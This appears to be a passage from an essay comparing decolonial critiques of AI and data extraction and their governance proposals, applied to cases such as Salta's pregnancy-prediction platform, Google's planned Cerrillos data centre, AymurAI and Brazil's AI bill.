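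Scholars closer to Quijano have almost the opposite complaint, that the theory is not decolonial enough. For Quijano's school, coloniality begins with Europe's belief that its viewpoint was neutral and valid for everyone. A theory mainly about extraction can leave this belief unchallenged, and a reader might conclude that stronger privacy law or national control of data would solve the problem. Couldry and Mejias give the point more weight in their later writing. They describe coloniality as the clearest explanation for the "sheer audacity" of AI companies that treat everything humanity has produced as material for their models.

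In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025) largely admires *Data Grab* and does not accuse it of stretching the word "colonial". But Arun objects that comparing data to land or oil suggests that data exists in a raw state, when somebody has to decide what to record and which categories to use. Arun compares the harm from these choices to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers, or with toilets for only one gender. Arun also thinks the book says too little about care work, such as that of the families who sustain outsourced workers. Arun finds it too hopeful about law as well, because contract and trade secret law help companies keep exclusive control of data, just as law once enabled the seizure of land.

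Arun's points about categories and care show how Couldry and Mejias differ from Varon and Peña. Couldry and Mejias list gender, with race and class, among the inequalities that data extraction makes worse, but the basic relation in their theory is between companies and anyone who produces data. Varon and Peña start from unequal treatment. A theory of what happens to everyone has trouble explaining why the Salta database held only girls and young women. The two accounts also differ on land. *Data Grab* has a section on AI and the environment, but it defines what is grabbed as data, not land.

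### Algorithmic colonisation

Birhane's claim is narrower than Couldry and Mejias's and easier to check. Birhane argues that Western technology companies control much of Africa's digital infrastructure and use it to make money and to shape social and political life. Corporations lead this colonialism as governments led the old one, although Birhane calls the line between the two "fuzzy".

Among other things, these companies take authority. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was making a population density map of most of Africa using computer vision, satellite images and population data. Birhane compares this to a conqueror's declaration of ownership, which creates a new fact by announcing it. Facebook had appointed itself to produce knowledge about where Africans live, and it justified the project as humanitarian aid and as a way of "connecting the unconnected". Birhane objects that nobody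 in Africa had asked Facebook to make the map, but does not show that it was inaccurate or hurt anyone, and a good population map could help a vaccination campaign.

Companies also take money, and Birhane's main example is digital lending in Kenya. Lending apps assess borrowers using their browsing history, "likes", location and spending on phone credit. Two of the most prominent, Branch and Tala, operate from California. Birhane argues that the lenders profit by keeping the poorest in debt, while their supporters say that small loans help people without bank accounts to start businesses. Birhane's figures are for Safaricom, Kenya's dominant phone company, which made a profit of $620 million in 2019 and used it to pay dividends. The British company Vodafone controlled 40 per cent of the shares, the Kenyan government owned 35 per cent, and mainly wealthy foreign investors held the other 25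 per cent.

These figures show that most of the profit left Kenya. They are much weaker evidence about lending, because Safaricom also earns money from calls, mobile data and payments, and more than a third of any dividend went to the Kenyan state. Default rates and interest charges from the lending apps would be better evidence of a debt trap, but Birhane gives neither.

Birhane also argues that imported tools often don't suit local conditions. The clearest example is mammogram screening, which doesn't involve AI. It has succeeded in rich countries, but a 2019 study found that it was not an effective way to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, their disease is more advanced when they see a doctor, and less treatment is available. Physical examination works better. Software built for patients elsewhere could fail for the same reasons.

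Imports can also prevent local alternatives from developing. Birhane reports that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, which leaves local developers to write add-ons for foreign packages. The figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from an advocacy group's web page and is at least seven years old. This dependence is the part of Birhane's account closest to the older economics of empire, in which colonies bought finished goods instead of making their own.

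Some of Birhane's cases do not fit the picture of Western corporations in control. Kenya's biometric identity scheme, which threatened to shut out minorities who had long struggled to obtain birth certificates, was a government project. Zimbabwe turned to China for facial recognition. Vumacam, a surveillance company operating in Johannesburg, is South African, and its software tends to flag Black people, especially manual labourers, as behaving unusually. Birhane relates this to apartheid, when the state used passbooks to control where Black people could go. Although this isn't colonisation by a foreign company, it is a good case of coloniality in Quijano's sense, since a racial order has outlasted the government that enforced it.

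Birhane criticizes the business model of the big technology monopolies, and states that this is not a rejection of AI, "or even of AI that is originally developed in the West". Birhane praises, for example, a model that detects early disease in cassava plants, which the Kenyan researcher Wayua developed with her team.

Birhane gives more weight than Varon and Peña to who builds a system and for whom. Most of Birhane's criticism doesn't apply to a tool that Africans make for local needs, whereas Varon and Peña doubt that Alerta Niñez should have existed, even though Chile's own government ran it. Birhane barely discusses land, and mentions colonial mining only as a comparison for microcredit. Birhane treats gender mainly as something that better data could reveal, writing that nobody has yet mapped Ethiopia's gender inequalities through data and that such data would be "invaluable" for long-term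 decisions. In 2023 Varon argued nearly the opposite about violence, saying that governments lack the will to act, not the data.

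## What does each account require of AI governance?

The four accounts differ on who should make decisions about AI, and only Varon and Peña begin by asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

### Collective consent

At the end of *Artificial intelligence and consent*, Varon and Peña ask anyone planning an AI system whether they should build it, with whom, and how they will remain accountable while it runs. Affected people should help companies and officials answer these questions, taking part from the first idea onwards. They should consent as a group and be able to withdraw that consent later.

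Varon and Peña's model is free, prior and informed consent, the standard in the United Nations' 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples. It requires a state to get a people's agreement before taking certain measures that affect them. Varon and Peña quote Article 10, which forbids states to remove indigenous peoples from their lands by force. Under the article, "no relocation shall take place without the free, prior and informed consent" of the people concerned, agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return. Varon and Peña ask why the same idea could not extend to data processing and AI.

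Article 10 is an awkward precedent, because it deals with removal from land and doesn't mention withdrawing consent. Article 19 of the same declaration would suit welfare software better. It calls for states to consult indigenous peoples, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. The Wichí in Salta could plausibly have invoked it against the pregnancy platform. But the declaration is not a binding treaty, and most of the people whom Latin American governments score are not indigenous, so collective consent for them would need new law.

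Varon and Peña raise a more basic reservation in a footnote. States negotiated the declaration among themselves, and its critics object that it treats indigenous peoples as subjects who receive rights from settler states, although they are nations older than those states. Varon and Peña ask why one party should only consent to an encounter that it could help shape. Similarly, a community that can only accept or reject a ministry's finished AI proposal has had no say in what problem the ministry is trying to solve.

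Collective consent also requires someone to speak for the community. An indigenous people may have a council or assembly, but the girls and young women in Salta's database had no such body. Their parents or neighbourhood leaders might have agreed to questions the girls did not want to answer. A ministry that asked whoever usually speaks for a district could easily repeat the mistake Segato sees in colonial officials, who dealt only with the men.

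Varon and Peña take from Sara Ahmed the idea that people who are in a position to say no may have a duty to say it alongside, or on behalf of, those who can't. This idea helps a mother who fears losing her benefit, but not someone who disagrees with her neighbours. One family may want to keep its data private when the others agree to share theirs, while another may want a service that the others reject. Varon and Peña do not say what should happen in either case. The best solution is probably to require collective consent as well as individual consent. The community could then veto a system, and any family could still refuse to supply data without losing benefits. A family that wanted a vetoed service would lose out, but any veto has this drawback.

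### The Oracle as a way to assess projects

Varon told the magazine Ding that the workshop game began in November 2017, when Coding Rights invited visitors to an AI conference in Rio de Janeiro to imagine a feminist algorithm. The conference was about inclusion, an idea she distrusted because it can mean joining something that other people designed from their own perspective.

The game was formerly called the Oracle for Transfeminist Futures. According to the rules on its website, Coding Rights' *The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies*, players receive a card reminding them who they are, an object, two values and a situation. They must invent a technology that takes the form of the object, embodies the values and deals with the situation. The deck also has joker cards, inspired by the Brazilian indigenous leader Ailton Krenak, with questions about whether the invention should exist and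 whose lives or history it would erase.

In their GISWatch chapter, Peña and Varon suggest using one or two of the values to see how a real AI project "ranks". They don't rank one themselves, but a player who drew "consent" and "agency" would have no trouble failing the Salta platform. A camera network in a dangerous neighbourhood would be harder to rank, because "security" and "autonomy" are both on the list and the game has no rule for weighing them.

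The result also depends on who is playing. Varon noticed that players in Latin America turned to drums, plants and ancestral knowledge far more than players in the United States or Europe did. When members of cooperatives and public servants from nine ministries played the game at an event hosted by Brazil's labour ministry, one of their ideas was a pair of "decolonial sandals" that would connect the wearer with the ancestral practices of the place they walked through. The Oracle could be a useful way to start a discussion before a ministry decides what to buy, but a regulator could not use it to approve or ban anything, because two groups could reach opposite results with the same cards.

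### Reforming AI research

Mohamed and colleagues propose three "tactics", which they do not present as a complete solution. They take the first, a "critical technical practice", from the computer scientist Philip Agre. Researchers would keep building AI but question its assumptions as they worked, instead of leaving this to a separate impact assessment.

This practice includes research on fairness and safety. Before making a system "fair", researchers would ask whom their definition of fairness protects. Technical AI safety deals partly with the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it does, and Mohamed and colleagues also ask whose wishes count.

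The second tactic is "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. Mohamed and colleagues' best example is software that rates how toxic online comments are. Affected users exposed its limitations, and the developers documented improvements in later releases. Mohamed and colleagues also recommend citizens' juries and designing systems with the communities that will use them. The third tactic is to build new political communities based on solidarity instead of benevolence. Examples include Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning network.

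An obvious objection is that this leaves power with the companies that employ such researchers. A company can hold citizens' juries and still decide what to release. In the toxicity example, users found the faults, but it was up to the developers to fix them.

Mohamed and colleagues describe the choice of what goes into a dataset as a power that AI researchers hold and must acknowledge. They warn against "predatory inclusion", which brings marginalised people into a system on terms that exploit them. They also want communities to have ways to "contest, redress and reverse" the use of AI. The power to reverse is the strongest part of their account, since a community that could have a system withdrawn would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. But they do not say who would oblige the company to comply, and they do not name any kind of system that nobody should build.

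### Resisting data collection

In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) call for "society-wide responses" and expect little from more ethical companies or from individuals who delete an app. They draw on the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea that a large economic change first reorganises social life, and a counter-movement then makes the result bearable. Regulation can make data colonialism "liveable" in this way without ending it.

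Couldry and Mejias's main example is the European Union's data protection regulation. They credit it with challenging the belief that processing personal data is simply what markets do, but lawmakers left continuous data collection in place. They also consider a stricter proposal from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who would limit how separate datasets are combined so that companies could not draw conclusions people had never agreed to. They reply that this restricts only the transfer of data, whereas its collection "must above all be challenged". They also oppose paying people for their data, because payment would help to legitimise the collection.

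Couldry and Mejias regard consent to continuous monitoring as "beside the point" because they think such monitoring damages the "space of the self", the basic integrity that people need in order to be free at all. If a community freely agreed to constant monitoring, Varon and Peña would have to accept its decision, at least until the community changed its mind, but Couldry and Mejias would still object. Their position protects communities from bad agreements, but it does so by overruling the communities' own decisions.

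Another of their arguments supports collective consent. Companies judge a person largely by patterns in other people's data, so one person's refusal gives little protection. If a whole group refused, companies would at least lack the data they need to find those patterns.

This programme would be hard to turn into law. A ban on continuous monitoring for profit would come close, but Couldry and Mejias do not draft one, and they end by calling for a challenge to the direction of capitalism as a whole. *The Costs of Connection* is not much more specific. Mohamed and colleagues list six tasks from it, including reframing what data is for and creating new social relations, but a legislature could not enact any of the six as written.

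### Safeguards and local tools

A government could act on Birhane's programme more easily than on Varon and Peña's. She asks states to maintain, revise and enforce safeguards for individual rights. Kenya's High Court gave an example of enforcement in January 2020, when it delayed the national biometric identity scheme until the government had proper legal protections in place.

Birhane also wants the people most at risk to be central at every step, from design to policymaking. Many ethical principles for AI aim at the best outcome for the greatest number, and a system can meet that standard while harming a minority. She concedes that proper consultation takes time and money and often conflicts with a company's business model. Companies are therefore unlikely to do it voluntarily, which is a good reason to make it a legal duty.

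Finally, Birhane wants African developers to build tools and databases for local communities. Buyers of imported systems should ask what the system is for, who benefits and who might lose. She rejects a single ethical framework for every country and does not list systems that nobody may build. Local development is the weaker half of this programme, since Vumacam, the surveillance company in Johannesburg, is itself South African and only the safeguards would restrain it.

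### Salta and Cerrillos

The platform in Salta is mainly a case about data, whereas Google's plan for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, is mainly about water. Google received a permit for the $200 million project in early 2020. The design had two data centre buildings, cooling towers and emergency generators with 871 tonnes of diesel, according to Universidad del Desarrollo's *Proyecto "Cerrillos Data Center" de Google con el Segundo Tribunal Ambiental* (2024). Santiago was already short of water, and residents and local officials protested. In December 2020 opponents filed two claims against the project. According to the summary in Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, the claims concerned water supply and air quality.

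In February 2022 Google proposed replacing the water-based cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, according to the judgment of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that heard the case. Two years later the court partly reversed the permit. La Tercera (2024) reported that the court found the environmental agency had poorly assessed the effect on Santiago's central aquifer, and sent the evaluation back to be revised to account for climate change. In September 2024 Google announced that it would rework the plans from scratch, according to Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one on environmental concerns* (2024).

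The table applies the four programmes to both cases. Apart from Varon and Peña's view of Salta, the verdicts are inferences from what the authors ask for elsewhere.

| Programme | Salta platform | Cerrillos data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Varon and Peña | Do not build it | Do not build it unless the people who depend on the aquifer agree |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Withdraw it, since the girls had no means to contest it | Involve residents in the decision |
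| Couldry and Mejias | Do not collect the data | Challenge the collection of the personal data it would store |
| Birhane | Do not run it without safeguards and the girls' involvement | Ask who controls it and who benefits |

All four programmes would have ruled out the Salta platform in the form it took. This agreement is weak support for any of them, because the platform's faulty testing was reason enough to stop it, without any appeal to colonialism. The programmes differ more over an improved version. Varon and Peña would still reject a list of poor girls. Birhane's objections would be weaker if young women in Salta had helped to design the tool, perhaps to find districts without contraceptive services.

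Only the territorial view applies directly to the data centre's use of water in Cerrillos. Couldry and Mejias locate the problem in the data, so they would object just as much to a data centre that used no water. Birhane says secure infrastructure for storing data could help improve health care and education, and she might welcome a data centre under local control. Mohamed and colleagues could call the loss of water dispossession, but they apply that category to policy and development projects and would have to extend it.

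A territorial view also explains why air cooling might not end the dispute, since a territory includes more than its aquifer. Residents on the northern edge of Santiago opposed an Amazon data centre partly because of a future power line. One described the hill there as a green space for recreation and community. A court rejected their appeals and the project is going ahead, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026).

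The residents of Cerrillos won because officials had assessed the water badly, and a competent assessment might have left the permit in place. A requirement for collective consent would have given them the right to refuse even if the assessment had been competent. But someone would first have had to decide whether the community was the district of Cerrillos or everyone in Santiago who depends on the aquifer.

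### AymurAI

Feminist premises can also lead people to build AI. The Argentine organisation DataGénero developed AymurAI with a criminal court in Buenos Aires to help courts publish data on their rulings about gender-based violence. The A+ Alliance, which backed the project, wants feminist groups to be able to analyse the violence without exposing the victims.

With AymurAI, a member of the court's staff loads a ruling, and the software highlights the details it detects. The staff member clicks on them to fill in a form, corrects any errors and validates the result, which becomes a new row in a dataset. A separate function removes identifying details from documents. The city's judicial council, the Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, describes both functions in its user manual, *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026), and reports that a committee officially approved the tool on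 24 September 2025 after a technical evaluation. The Swedish university KTH reports that several Argentine criminal courts use it and that it does not rely on a large language model. Sensitive information never leaves the court system, according to Digital Futures' *AI with a Purpose*.

AymurAI records what judges have already decided, which exposes the courts to scrutiny, whereas the Salta platform made predictions about girls. AymurAI fits Birhane's call for local tools and for data on gender inequality. It also partly meets Varon's objection to collecting more data on violence, because activists can use published data to put pressure on governments. But official approval is not evidence that the tool has reduced violence or changed any rulings. Varon and Peña's question about consent also applies, since a woman who reported an assault did not necessarily agree to have her case included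 in a dataset, even an anonymous one.

### Brazil's AI bill

Some of these ideas have entered the debate over Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate approved in December 2024. The Rights on the Net Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede), an alliance of Brazilian organisations that has included Coding Rights, argued for regulation in 2023. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) warned that without regulation, AI could entrench "racist and colonial" perspectives.

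The coalition returned to the bill in December 2025 with a letter to the Chamber of Deputies, which Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) summarises. It asked the deputy in charge, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to release the text of his report and give civil society time to study any changes to the Senate's version. Varon may not share all of the coalition's position, but it resembles the demand in her and Peña's footnote that people should help to shape a decision before they are asked to accept it. In late May 2026 the bill was due to return to the Chamber's agenda, together with a government bill to create a national system for regulating AI, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).
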